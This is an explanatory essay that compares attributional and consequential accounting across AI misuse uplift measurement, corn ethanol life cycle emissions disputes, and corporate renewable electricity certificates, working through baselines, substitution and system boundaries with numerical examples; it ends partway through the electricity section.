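# Attributional and consequential accounting in measuring AI misuse uplift and marginal harm

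## Share of the harm or change in the harm: two ways to measure AI misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to write malicious software, defraud people at scale or work towards a biological weapon. Companies, governments and researchers try to measure how much harm AI models cause because the answer affects which models a company releases, which safeguards it builds and who is liable afterwards. "How much harm" can mean either the share of existing harm attributed to a model or the change in total harm caused by releasing it. The two figures can differ greatly for the same model.

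Environmental scientists who work on life cycle assessment (LCA) have argued over the same two quantities since the early 1990s, and they call the two approaches attributional and consequential accounting. People who study AI misuse mostly use the terms "uplift" and "marginal risk", and those discussed below do not use the environmental terms. The comparison between the two fields is therefore an analogy, and its value depends on whether it sorts the AI evidence correctly.

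### The two questions in life cycle assessment

A life cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental burdens of a product from raw material to waste. For a cotton shirt, these include the fertiliser on the field, the electricity in the mill, years of hot washes and the landfill or incinerator. Results often conflict. Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, notes that this was clear almost from the start, and prefers to think of LCA as a family of methods because decades of standardising have not made it deliver one objective answer. The family split over which data to use for inputs such as electricity, and over how to divide the burdens of a factory that makes several products. Over the 1990s, practitioners came to believe that the opposing camps were answering different questions.

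Ekvall takes his definitions from a 2009 paper by Göran Finnveden and colleagues. An attributional LCA aims to describe "environmentally relevant physical flows to and from a life cycle and its subsystems", while a consequential LCA aims to show "how environmentally relevant flows will change in response to possible decisions". More generally, attributional accounting measures what share of an existing total belongs to a product, company or model under a stated rule, and consequential accounting measures how a decision changes the total, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Schaubroeck, Schaubroeck and colleagues (2021) give much the same definitions in *Attributional & consequential life cycle assessment*, and add that attributional figures must be additive, meaning that the figures for all the parts sum to the actual total.

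### A plant that makes heat and electricity

Ekvall's standard example is a combined heat-and-power plant in Sweden. It burns fuel to produce hot water for district heating and electricity for the grid. Anyone measuring the emissions of the heat has to decide how to account for the electricity.

Attributional accounting handles this by partitioning. The analyst picks a property that both products have, such as energy content or price, and divides the plant's emissions in proportion to it. Suppose the plant emits 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide while delivering 60 megawatt-hours of heat and 40 of electricity. Partitioning by energy content assigns 18 tonnes to the heat. If electricity sells for twice as much per megawatt-hour as heat, partitioning by price assigns the heat only about 13 tonnes. Each figure is correct under its own rule. Ekvall sees a case for price, because expected profit is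 usually the reason for running the plant, but he also advises analysts to consider what their audience will accept as fair.

If demand for heat keeps the plant running, a consequential study attributes all 30 tonnes to the heat instead of splitting them, then subtracts the emissions that the plant's 40 megawatt-hours of electricity displace elsewhere on the grid. If that electricity replaces power from a gas-fired station that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it saves 16 tonnes, so the heat adds 14 tonnes to the world's emissions. If it replaces coal power at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it saves 36 tonnes, so the heat lowers total emissions by 6 tonnes. Only the substitution (the use of one product in place of another) differs between the two cases.

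The system boundary, which defines the people, steps and effects that count, also differs. The consequential study has a wider boundary that includes a power station with no pipe or contract connecting it to the heated homes. A consequential boundary can also be narrower. When a steel mill sells residual heat that it would otherwise have cooled off, the sale does not change how much steel it makes, so Ekvall would leave the mill's emissions out of a consequential study of the heat and count only the cooling that no longer takes place.

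Attributional studies usually use average data, which give the total burden of a production system divided by its total output. Consequential studies usually use marginal data, which give the extra burden of a small increase in demand. The gap between the two is large in Norway and Sweden, which burn little fossil fuel for power. An attributional study using average data can lead to the conclusion that the efficiency of electric appliances hardly matters there. Ekvall doubts that a consequential study would lead to the same conclusion, because the Nordic grid trades with its neighbours and extra demand can delay the closure of a coal plant. Schaubroeck and colleagues hold that either kind of assessment may use average or marginal data, since they define the method by the question being studied rather than by the data.

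Ekvall rates the consequential approach as more accurate but the attributional approach as better on most other counts, including cost, clarity and resistance to abuse. He worries that the results of a consequential study do not converge as the study is refined. Adding one more causal link can turn a positive result negative, and models of the Nordic power system give very different marginal effects depending on assumptions about future fuel prices and policy. He would present the results as the consequences foreseeable within a chosen framework, not as the actual consequences. The results of an attributional study do converge, but sometimes on a precise answer that supports the wrong decision. The National Academies' *Current Methods for Life-Cycle Analyses of Low-Carbon Transportation Fuels* (2022) recommends matching the method to the question, using attributional analysis to assign emissions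 to products and consequential analysis to judge a proposed action. This distinction matters a good deal in the dispute over biofuels.

### The vocabulary of AI misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Absolute risk is the total level of risk, with no baseline subtracted. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, which is the situation without the model or without the decision to release it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good estimates of their absolute probability, but comparing two situations can still be informative.

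Marginal risk is a consequential idea because it compares a world with the model to a world without it. Absolute risk corresponds to the total of which an attributional account would assign each model a share, so it is not the attributional counterpart of marginal risk. The closest thing to attributional evidence in this field is the threat-intelligence report, in which a company or security firm lists attacks that used an AI system.

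Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's success at a harmful task, compared with the same person or a similar one without it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), organisations use the word differently: the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute reserves it for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

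Putting a number on these terms requires choosing a baseline, a system boundary and an assumption about substitution. The baseline causes the most trouble in practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether AI models pose risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The *International AI Safety Report* defines marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. If a new model is exactly as useful to criminals as one already on the market, and they can switch freely between the two, the new model could have considerable marginal risk under the California wording but none under the international one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two options a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the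 most risk-enabling models already available. The paper warns against a drift towards the post-AI baseline.

Companies often don't specify a baseline for comparison in their documents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds in three developers' safety frameworks, the companies' published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold specified a baseline, "without generative AI". OpenAI's two thresholds specified none, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other baselines in use, including human performance and a company's own previous model.

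The boundary of a measurement can be as narrow as one attacker doing one task, or wide enough to include everyone who might attack, their victims, and defenders. Defenders can use the same AI capabilities to find and fix a software flaw before an attacker exploits it. Substitution refers to what attackers would turn to if a particular model were unavailable. They might switch to another model that works just as well, or they might be unable to because they don't know of a suitable one or lack the hardware to run it.

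### One set of attacks, three figures

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices affect the result. Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times in a year. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed. With an existing model, 1.8% succeed. A company then releases a new model that raises the rate to 2%, and all the attackers adopt it. If the company had not released the new model, 60% of the attackers would have used the existing one and 40% would have worked without AI.

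With the release, there are 20 successful attacks. Without it, there would have been 600 × 1.8% = 10.8 successes among the attackers who fell back on the existing model and 400 × 1% = 4 among the rest, for a total of 14.8. Without any AI, there would have been 10.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 × 2% | How many successful attacks passed through the new model? |
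| 10 more | 20 − 10 | How many more attacks succeed than in a world without AI? |
| 5.2 more | 20 − 14.8 | How many more attacks succeed because of this release? |

The 20 is an attributional figure, and it depends on a rule that gives the model full credit for every success in which the attacker used it. Another rule might give half the credit to the attacker's own skill and other tools, which would leave the model with 10, a figure unrelated to the 10 in the table. The 20 equals the absolute level of harm only because every attacker switched to the new model. If 300 of them had stayed with the existing model, there would have been 19.4 successes, 14 with the new model and 5.4 with the existing one.

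The other two figures are both consequential, but they use different baselines. The figure of ten additional attacks is relative to a world without AI, which is useful to a government that wants to know how much worse AI has made a type of crime. It doesn't measure the effect of any decision the company could make, because withholding one model would not bring back a world without AI. The figure of 5.2 measures the effect of releasing the company's model instead of withholding it. It is lower by 4.8 because the existing model would have made that many attacks possible anyway.

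Everything in the third figure turns on the 60%. Write *N* for the number of attempts, *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the success rates without AI, with the existing model and with the new one, and *s* for the share of attackers who would otherwise use the existing model. The change due to the release is then

*N* × [*p*₂ − *s* × *p*₁ − (1 − *s*) × *p*₀],

which with these numbers comes to 10 − 8*s*. If no attacker would have switched to the existing model, the release causes 10 extra successes. If all of them would have, it causes 2. So a company that assumes perfect substitution will report a fifth of the harm reported by one that assumes none, and both can be scrupulous about every other number. The switching share is also the hardest quantity in the example to observe, because it describes what criminals would have done in a situation that did not arise.

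### What a randomized trial measures

The most rigorous evidence on uplift comes from randomized trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give one group an AI model and have both attempt the same task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the common arrangement, in which the control group has ordinary internet access but no AI assistance. Since chance alone decides who gets the model, a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the model. A trial is a good form of consequential accounting because it has a real comparison group, whereas an LCA analyst would have to rely on a model of the electricity market.

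But a trial has a very narrow boundary, because it measures a change in individual performance, not a share of total harm or a change in total harm. In the example, a trial comparing the new model with the internet alone would ideally show success rates of 2% and 1%, an uplift of one percentage point. Converting that to 10 extra successful attacks requires multiplying by 1,000 attempts and assuming that every attacker uses the model, that the number of attempts stays the same and that attackers would otherwise have only the internet. If the control group had the existing model instead, the uplift would be 0.2 points, which scales up to 2 attacks. Neither trial gives the figure of 5.2, because neither includes any information about the 60%.

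Anterola and colleagues write the wider calculation as a product. For each route to harm, expected harm is the yearly number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm per success:

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all routes. A trial helps estimate *P* but doesn't show whether AI also changes *N* or *h*. Suppose the new model in the example draws in 200 people who would otherwise never have tried. There are now 1,200 attempts and 24 successes, and the effect of the release rises from 5.2 to 9.2, while the trial result stays at one percentage point. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, which makes the success rate one of four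 factors. It has separate terms for efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (reaching larger or better-defended victims).

Evidence on the number of attacks is poor. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that AI is contributing to the speed and scale of cyberattacks but says its exact effect on their frequency is unknown. Recorded attacks have gone up, but part of the rise may reflect better detection.

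Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run randomized trials of AI uplift and conclude that a trial estimates the effect of a specific model, for a specific population, on a specific task, at one point in time. Real attackers do not volunteer for studies, so students or professionals stand in for them. Some control groups get a search engine, while others get human experts or alternative software. Control participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home, which would make the two groups more alike and the measured uplift too small. One interviewee pointed out that a trial has to fix one pathway to the harmful outcome, and that finding no uplift on that pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Another complaint was that studies measure how well people use AI today, when the safety question is often how well they will use an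 already released model after a few years of practice.

Sample size also limits these trials. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total. Researchers therefore tend to need tasks at which people succeed more often than real attackers probably do, and they must then convert the results before they apply to rare events.

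A relative result can also mislead, because the same relative increase can represent very different amounts of harm. The trial in the example could truthfully report that the model doubles an attacker's chance of success. If that chance was 1%, doubling it would mean up to ten more successful attacks a year if there are 1,000 attempts a year, but one more per decade if there are ten attempts a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating increases in risk in absolute terms, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

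## Corn ethanol: how indirect effects can reverse a result

American producers make ethanol mostly from corn, and fuel companies blend it into gasoline. Burning it releases carbon dioxide that the corn recently took out of the air, so it ought to add less to the atmosphere than petroleum does. Congress passed the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. The law requires fuel companies to blend in rising volumes of biofuel, and corn ethanol qualifies only if its life cycle emissions are at least 20% below those of gasoline. Estimates of those emissions range from about 40% below gasoline's to nearly double them. Much of that range comes from the carbon that farmers release when higher corn prices lead them to plough up new land.

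### Land at the other end of the market

Early studies of ethanol counted emissions along the supply chain, including the farm, the distillery and the tanker truck, credited the carbon that the crop absorbs, and found ethanol cleaner than gasoline. Searchinger and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, objected that these studies ignored how farmers elsewhere respond. When corn goes to a distillery instead of feeding cattle or people, grain prices rise, and farmers around the world clear forest and grassland to replace the missing grain, which releases carbon from trees and soil. Economists call this indirect land use change. An analyst who traces only the supply chain will miss it, because the cleared land is not part of ethanol's supply chain.

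Using a model of world agriculture, Searchinger and colleagues estimated that corn ethanol nearly doubles emissions over 30 years instead of cutting them by 20%, and that it takes 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing land. Suppose a car fleet emits 100 units a year on gasoline and 80 on ethanol, before counting land clearing. Saving 20 units a year for 167 years offsets about 3,340 units, so the clearing must have released that much at the start. Spread over 30 years, this adds 111 units a year and brings ethanol to 191. Spread over 100 years, it adds 33 and brings ethanol to 113. The emissions are the same in both calculations, but the result depends on the period chosen, and the 30-year period is a convention that acts as a system boundary in time.

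The amount of land cleared is harder to estimate, because not all the missing grain has to come from new land. When prices rise, farmers can grow more on existing fields and consumers can buy less. Searchinger and colleagues assumed that average yields do not respond to price. According to Resources for the Future's *Indirect Land-Use Change*, a review by an economic research institute, modellers using GTAP, a model of the world economy maintained at Purdue University, later assumed that a 10% rise in crop prices lifts yields by 2.5%. In 2010 that model gave land use emissions of 27 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of ethanol, about 72% less than the 2008 estimate. (Carbon dioxide equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.) By 2017 the figure had fallen to 12 grams, after modellers added a category of land that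 alternates between crops and pasture and let farmers grow more than one crop a year on the same field.

Other researchers have criticised those changes, and the models' estimates still differ. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared several models in 2023, one gave a slightly negative estimate of corn ethanol's land use emissions. Resources for the Future reports broad agreement on the effect's existence and mechanism, but not on its size. It also says the models depend on assumptions about future markets and technology that nobody can check directly against past data.

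### From 21% below gasoline to 24% above

When the EPA wrote the rules for the expanded standard in 2010, it projected that by 2022 corn ethanol would emit 73.2 grams per megajoule, against 93.1 for gasoline, a saving of 21.4% and just enough to qualify. Beyond supply-chain emissions, the ethanol figure included 30.1 grams for land conversion abroad and minus 3.8 grams for land in the United States, where the agency expected a small net benefit. Without those two items, the figure would have been 46.9 grams, about half that of gasoline.

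Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, replaced the domestic part of that projection with an estimate based on what farmers did between 2008 and 2016. They first used a statistical model to separate the effect of the 2007 expansion on prices from the effects of weather, grain stocks and foreign demand. They estimated that the expansion added 20.8 billion litres of ethanol a year and raised the price of corn by 31%. Soybean and wheat prices rose by about a fifth, as demand for corn spilled over to other crops.

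They then estimated how farmers respond to such prices, using crop records for 3.6 million fields and a federal survey that tracks land moving between crops, pasture and conservation. Farmers planted 2.8 million more hectares of corn than they otherwise would have, an increase of 8.7%. Total cropland was 2.1 million hectares larger. Most of the additional land was grassland that farmers had ploughed up, and the rest was cropland that they would otherwise have returned to grass.

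The final step was to convert the changes in land use into emissions. Lark and colleagues estimated the carbon lost from soil and vegetation, plus the carbon that retired fields would have absorbed, at 398 million tonnes. Spread over 30 years and 20.8 billion litres a year, that is 29.7 grams per megajoule. Nitrous oxide from the additional fertiliser adds 9 grams, for a total of 38.7. Replacing the EPA's figure of minus 3.8 with this total raises ethanol's emissions to 115.7 grams per megajoule, 24% above gasoline's.

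Lark and colleagues made the same substitution in two other official estimates, one from California's fuel regulator and one from GREET, a fuel emissions model that Argonne National Laboratory develops for the US government.

| Starting estimate | As published (g/MJ) | With the domestic land emissions of Lark and colleagues (g/MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2010 projection for 2022 | 73.2 (21% below gasoline) | 115.7 (24% above) |
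| California, 2019 values | 71.0 (24% below) | 104.7 (12.5% above) |
| GREET, 2020 defaults | 53.6 (42% below) | 90.3 (3% below) |

So the well-known 24% also depends on the EPA's other numbers, including its high estimate for land abroad. Lark and colleagues acknowledge that replacing one component of someone else's assessment is no substitute for a full reanalysis with consistent boundaries. They also regard their result as a lower bound because their models cover only the United States.

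The first step, estimating the rise in corn prices, has a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 70%. Lark and colleagues did not carry this uncertainty into the later steps, so their fairly narrow intervals for land and carbon are based on a fixed 30% price rise. If the true rise was near the bottom of the range, farmers converted much less land because of ethanol than estimated, and emissions per litre would be correspondingly lower.

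### Corn that would otherwise have gone unplanted

The Renewable Fuels Association, an industry group, answered that the area planted with corn had not grown since the standard began. Inside Climate News' *Corn-Based Ethanol May Be Worse For the Climate Than Gasoline* quotes Lark's response: "Without this policy, there would have been a big decrease in corn."

Both statements can be true. In the regions that the study models, corn would have covered an average of 31.7 million hectares without the 2007 expansion, which added 2.8 million hectares and brought the total to 34.5 million. If farmers had also been planting 34.5 million hectares before the law changed, corn area would have stayed the same, but the policy would still be responsible for 2.8 million hectares. Rising yields could have let farmers meet the rest of the demand from less land. Before-and-after figures measure a policy's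 effect only if nothing else would have changed without it.

The study's baseline is a world in which Congress left the 2005 version of the standard in place. That version required roughly as much ethanol as refiners needed anyway to meet clean air rules. The 2.8 million hectares are therefore the effect of the later law compared with the 2005 one. A study of the whole ethanol industry would need a different baseline, such as a world without ethanol.

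### The dispute over soil carbon

Farzad Taheripour and colleagues published a long critique on the GREET website within weeks of the study. In December, the US Department of Agriculture published its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), which drew on that critique. Both groups accept that land use belongs in the calculation. They mainly argue that Lark and colleagues overestimated how much carbon each converted hectare loses.

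Much of the converted land came from the Conservation Reserve Program, under which the government pays farmers to keep fields in grass or other permanent cover for 10 to 15 years. This land was cropland before it entered the programme, so USDA reasons that ploughing it again can release no more soil carbon than it has gained since. The study's figures imply a loss of about 73 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per acre. To store that much in 15 years, each acre would need to gain 4.85 tonnes a year, but the figure in USDA's own model is about 0.4. Even if every field had been out of production for 30 years, the required gain would be 2.4 tonnes a year. USDA attributes the discrepancy to the formula for soil carbon losses, which it considers more suitable for long-established grassland. More than a quarter of the grassland measurements behind the formula came from two Canadian studies, published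 in 1945 and 1982.

Lark and colleagues had already answered most of these points in April 2022, in their *Reply to Taheripour et al*. They wrote that many of the grasslands behind the formula had at some point been ploughed, heavily grazed or cut for hay, and that much of the conservation land has had longer than 15 years to recover because landowners often renew their contracts. In turn, they criticised the soil carbon figures in GREET. As far as they knew, nobody had rigorously tested those figures against field measurements. Under the figures for land that alternates between crops and pasture, the soil gains carbon when farmers convert it to cropland.

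The reply is weaker on whether the method overestimates losses from land with a history of cultivation. Some of the same researchers warned in 2019 that it might, but they now say that the warning misdescribed the data behind the formula. They also concede that direct measurements of conservation land before and after ploughing, which would settle the matter, are "notably lacking".

If USDA is right that the land carbon is ten times too high, the 29.7 grams shrink to 3, and ethanol comes out at 89 grams on the EPA's other numbers, 4% below gasoline. Taheripour and colleagues also argue that the study counts nitrous oxide twice, which Lark and colleagues deny. Also removing that item brings ethanol to 80 grams, 14% below gasoline. So on the EPA's numbers, the critics' corrections would overturn the finding that ethanol is worse than gasoline, but ethanol would still fall short of the 20% saving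 that the law requires. With GREET's much lower figure for land abroad, the land carbon correction alone puts ethanol about 32% below gasoline.

USDA's other main objection is that the 2007 law was not the only cause of the growth in ethanol demand. Demand also grew because oil was expensive and because refiners needed a replacement for MTBE, a gasoline additive that states had banned. Lark and colleagues respond that their baseline already includes the ethanol that replaced MTBE, and that a litre of extra demand has the same effect on land whatever caused it. The second reply supports their estimate of emissions per litre but not their estimate of the law's effect, because if high oil prices would have brought about some of the extra ethanol anyway, the law caused less of the damage.

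### Three assumptions behind "20% cleaner"

All this modelling would be unnecessary if a government could take a supply-chain figure and multiply it by the amount of fuel. Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013), in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, explain why it can't. Analysts routinely present an attributional result, such as "ethanol emits 20% less than gasoline", as if switching to ethanol would cut emissions by that percentage. The effect of a policy, though, is a consequential quantity. For each activity *i* in the economy, let *q*ᵢ be its quantity and *e*ᵢ its emissions per unit without the policy, and let *q*′ᵢ and *e*′ᵢ be the same quantities with the policy. Then

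Δ*E* = Σ (*q*′ᵢ × *e*′ᵢ − *q*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ).

The sum covers ethanol and gasoline, but also cattle, forests, fertiliser plants and everything else that emits. The usual reading of an attributional study replaces it with something much shorter, in which *Q* is the amount of ethanol that the policy adds:

Δ*E* = *Q* × (*e*_ethanol − *e*_gasoline).

The two formulas agree under three assumptions. One is that total activity stays the same, so that each megajoule of ethanol replaces a full megajoule of gasoline. Suppose gasoline emits 93 grams per megajoule and ethanol 73, and a mandate adds 100 megajoules of ethanol. The short formula gives a saving of 2,000 grams. But the added fuel can lower the price of oil and lead people to drive more. If the ethanol displaces only 70 megajoules of gasoline, it adds 7,300 grams of emissions and avoids 6,510, a net increase of 790 grams, even though ethanol is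 more than a fifth cleaner per megajoule. With these numbers, the mandate reduces emissions only if it displaces more than about 78 megajoules of gasoline.

Another assumption is that the policy does not change other systems. The argument about indirect land use change concerns how badly ethanol violates this assumption. The short formula has no term for forests, so better data on distilleries cannot make up for the omission.

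The remaining assumption is that emissions per unit do not depend on scale. Average emissions from existing cornfields may not predict emissions from the next million hectares, since farmers tend to be using the best land already. Lark and colleagues describe the land farmers converted as marginal and on steeper slopes. An accurate estimate for one small distillery can therefore be wrong for a national mandate. Scaling up one attacker's gain from an AI model to a change in total harm requires the same three assumptions.

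### Can anyone check a consequential result?

The paper drew several replies. Bruce Dale and Seungdo Kim argued that nobody can test the predictions of a consequential study in the real world. Miguel Brandão and colleagues argued that attributional figures have their own proper uses. Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang titled their commentary *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA*, suggesting that advocates credited the method with powers it doesn't have.

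In their *Response to "On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA"* (2014), Plevin and colleagues called this last charge a straw man. Their original paper had said that consequential results depend on the chosen scenario, that different models can give different but equally plausible answers, and that even the best practical study cannot give a definitive figure for what will happen. They think decision-makers need to know about this uncertainty. If credible models of a fuel mandate range from a modest saving to a large increase in emissions, a government that sees the whole range, rather than just a precise figure of 20%, can look for a policy that does acceptably well across it.

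The objection about testing is still serious. Ekvall's worry that consequential results do not converge fits the history of the GTAP estimates, which fell by more than half in seven years as modellers revised their assumptions. Retrospective studies help somewhat, because they can use observed prices and land use under the policy and need to model only the world without it. Resources for the Future cites one such study, which attributed about a fifth of the conversion of forest to oil palm in Indonesia and Malaysia between 2002 and 2018 to demand for biofuel. But the results still depend on a model of the world without the policy, as the soil carbon dispute shows. An attributional figure avoids this problem unless people use it as a forecast, as they do in biofuel policy.

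The National Academies also considered a national low-carbon fuel standard, which, like those in California and Oregon, would give each fuel a carbon intensity score and require the average to fall over time. The committee warned that wider use of a fuel with a low score could still raise total emissions, depending on how the policy works. It therefore advised governments to do a consequential assessment of the whole policy before adopting it, and to check that the policy is likely to reduce emissions. That assessment should also cover changes in the use of other fuels, which addresses the first of the three assumptions. Attributional analysis remains useful for finding savings within a known supply chain.

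The committee allowed the methods to be combined, but said that anyone who puts attributional and consequential figures in one score should say so and explain the implications. It also said that a regulator that leaves some consequences out of a score should document the reasons and implications. Both practices are common in fuel rules. California adds an estimate for indirect land use change to each fuel's score, which affects the value of every gallon. The European Union judged the estimates too uncertain for that and instead limits how much fuel from food and feed crops can count towards its targets.

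### A boundary set by law

Since 2025 the United States has paid producers of cleaner fuels through the 45Z tax credit, which depends on an emissions score from a version of GREET. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines to Determine Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Clean Transportation Fuel* (2025) included indirect land use change in the system boundary, along with changes in livestock and other crops. In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which requires the score to exclude "any emissions attributed to indirect land use change" for fuel produced after 31 December 2025.

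The IRS's *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit; Emissions Rates* (2026) explains how to apply the change. The first version of the model to reflect the new law came out in June 2026. Producers who use an older version must subtract the line for indirect land use change from their results. The ethanol a distillery made in January therefore has a lower score than the ethanol it made in December, even if the distillery changed nothing.

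The U.S. Department of Energy's September 2026 edition of the guidelines gives illustrative figures for the indirect effects of corn ethanol, in grams per megajoule:

| Indirect effect | Fuel made in 2025 | Fuel made after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Land use change | 5.75 | excluded |
| Livestock | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| Other crops | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Total | 4.58 | −1.17 |

All three effects come from the same economic model, and all arise because more demand for corn changes prices and what farmers produce. The law removed the largest effect and kept the other two. Because the livestock effect is negative, the remaining indirect effects together now lower corn ethanol's score. A rule that dropped all indirect effects would at least have been consistently attributional. This one combines a supply-chain figure with some of the consequences and leaves out the one that caused the dispute. The exclusion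 lowers the scores of some other fuels by more, such as biodiesel from soybean oil (11.9 grams) and from canola oil (15.1 grams).

The change raises the tax credit for some producers. Producers that meet certain labour requirements get a credit per gallon of road fuel equal to one dollar, before adjustment for inflation, times the fraction by which the fuel's score falls below a baseline of 47.4 grams per megajoule. The IRS rounds that fraction to the nearest tenth, and fuels above the baseline get nothing. Suppose two distilleries' emissions do not change between 2025 and 2026. The first distillery's ethanol scored 42 grams in 2025, which is 11% below the baseline and rounds to a credit of 10 cents. In 2026 it scores 36.25, which is 24% below and rounds to 20 cents. The second distillery's ethanol scored 50 grams in 2025 and earned nothing, but in 2026 it scores 44.25 and earns 10 cents.

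The ethanol industry sees the exclusion as the correction of an error. DTN (2026) reported that the head of the trade group Growth Energy welcomed the removal of "flawed indirect land-use change penalties" when the new model came out. But leaving the item out has the same effect on the score as setting it to zero, and few of the models support zero. The estimates vary enough that it is reasonable to doubt the 5.75 figure, but Resources for the Future concludes that omitting the item entirely is unlikely to produce accurate assessments.

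The law still uses counterfactuals in some cases. Producers who make gas from animal manure get credit for methane that would have escaped if the farm had kept storing the manure as before. That baseline was a national average for 2025, but for later fuel it can be the farm's own previous practice, which is more accurate and easier to exploit. A new farm has no previous practice, and the IRS worries that new farms would start with the most polluting method available to claim a larger reduction later. For now, farms that open after 8 September 2026 cannot use their own baseline.

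A score also cannot show whether the credit itself reduces emissions. That depends on how much additional ethanol the larger payments lead to, how much gasoline it displaces and how much land it takes. Lark and colleagues estimate that each additional billion gallons of ethanol a year raises the price of corn by 5.6% and expands US cropland by 0.4%. Under the 2025 law, ethanol's score excludes carbon from the new cropland it causes.

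## Green electricity purchases: counting a company's emissions and measuring its effect

Many companies say they run on 100% renewable electricity while drawing power from a grid that burns coal and gas. These claims usually rest on certificates. In many countries, a wind farm or hydroelectric dam receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell that certificate to a buyer who never uses the electricity. *Reporting scope 2 emissions* (Simmonds and Bentley, 2025) notes that companies buy certificates separately from power and match them to their consumption only once a year. Certificates for solar power generated on a July afternoon can therefore cover a factory's night shift in January.

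The rules for reporting these purchases come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership of two non-profit organisations whose standards thousands of companies use. It sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from facilities the company controls, scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain. Since 2015 its guidance has required two figures for scope 2, as the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure depends on the company's contracts and certificates.

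### Certificates from an old dam

Suppose a small grid gets 200 megawatt-hours from an old dam, which emits nothing, and 800 from gas-fired stations, which emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Total emissions are 320 tonnes, an average of 0.32 per megawatt-hour. A company that uses 100 megawatt-hours reports 32 tonnes under either method. It then buys certificates for 100 megawatt-hours of the dam's output, and its market-based figure drops to zero. But the dam would have run anyway, so the gas-fired stations burn as much gas as before and the grid still emits 320 tonnes.

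In principle, the 32 tonnes move to the other customers, who use the residual mix, the average for electricity that nobody has claimed. Here it consists of 100 megawatt-hours from the dam and 800 from gas, so together they report all 320 tonnes. If they use the ordinary grid average instead, they report 288 tonnes, and nobody reports the remaining 32. The GHG Protocol has proposed ending that option. Under the proposal, companies with no residual mix available would have to use a figure for fossil power, which here would give the other customers 360 tonnes, 40 too many.

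Suppose instead that the company signs a long-term contract that leads a developer to build a wind farm it would not otherwise have built. The wind farm generates 100 megawatt-hours, gas generation falls by the same amount, and the grid's emissions fall to 280 tonnes.

| Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Certificates from the old dam | Contract for a new wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| Company's market-based emissions | 0 | 0 |
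| Company's location-based emissions | 32 | 28 |
| Change in the grid's emissions | 0 | −40 |

The market-based figure is the same for a purchase that changed nothing and one that prevented 40 tonnes. The wind farm lowers the location-based figure, but only by 4 tonnes, because all the grid's customers share the improvement.

An inventory can also show an increase when emissions have actually fallen. Suppose a company installs a battery and charges it with 10 megawatt-hours of midday solar power that the grid would otherwise have wasted. In the evening the battery returns 8.5 megawatt-hours and displaces gas power, which avoids 3.4 tonnes of emissions. But the 1.5 megawatt-hours lost in the battery add to the company's electricity use. At the grid's annual average of 0.32 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its reported emissions rise by about half a tonne.

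### Estimating what a purchase caused

The GHG Protocol takes its terms for this distinction from life cycle assessment. Its *Public Consultation* (2025) on the electricity sector describes a company's inventory as attributional accounting and the estimated effect of a project as consequential accounting. Both scope 2 figures are attributional.

A consequential estimate depends on which power stations respond to the purchase. When a new solar farm starts up, only some stations, called the marginal ones, reduce their output. Which stations are marginal varies with the hour and the season. In California or Spain, which already have a lot of solar power, another solar farm may partly displace existing solar farms. In Georgia or Poland, it is more likely to displace coal or gas.

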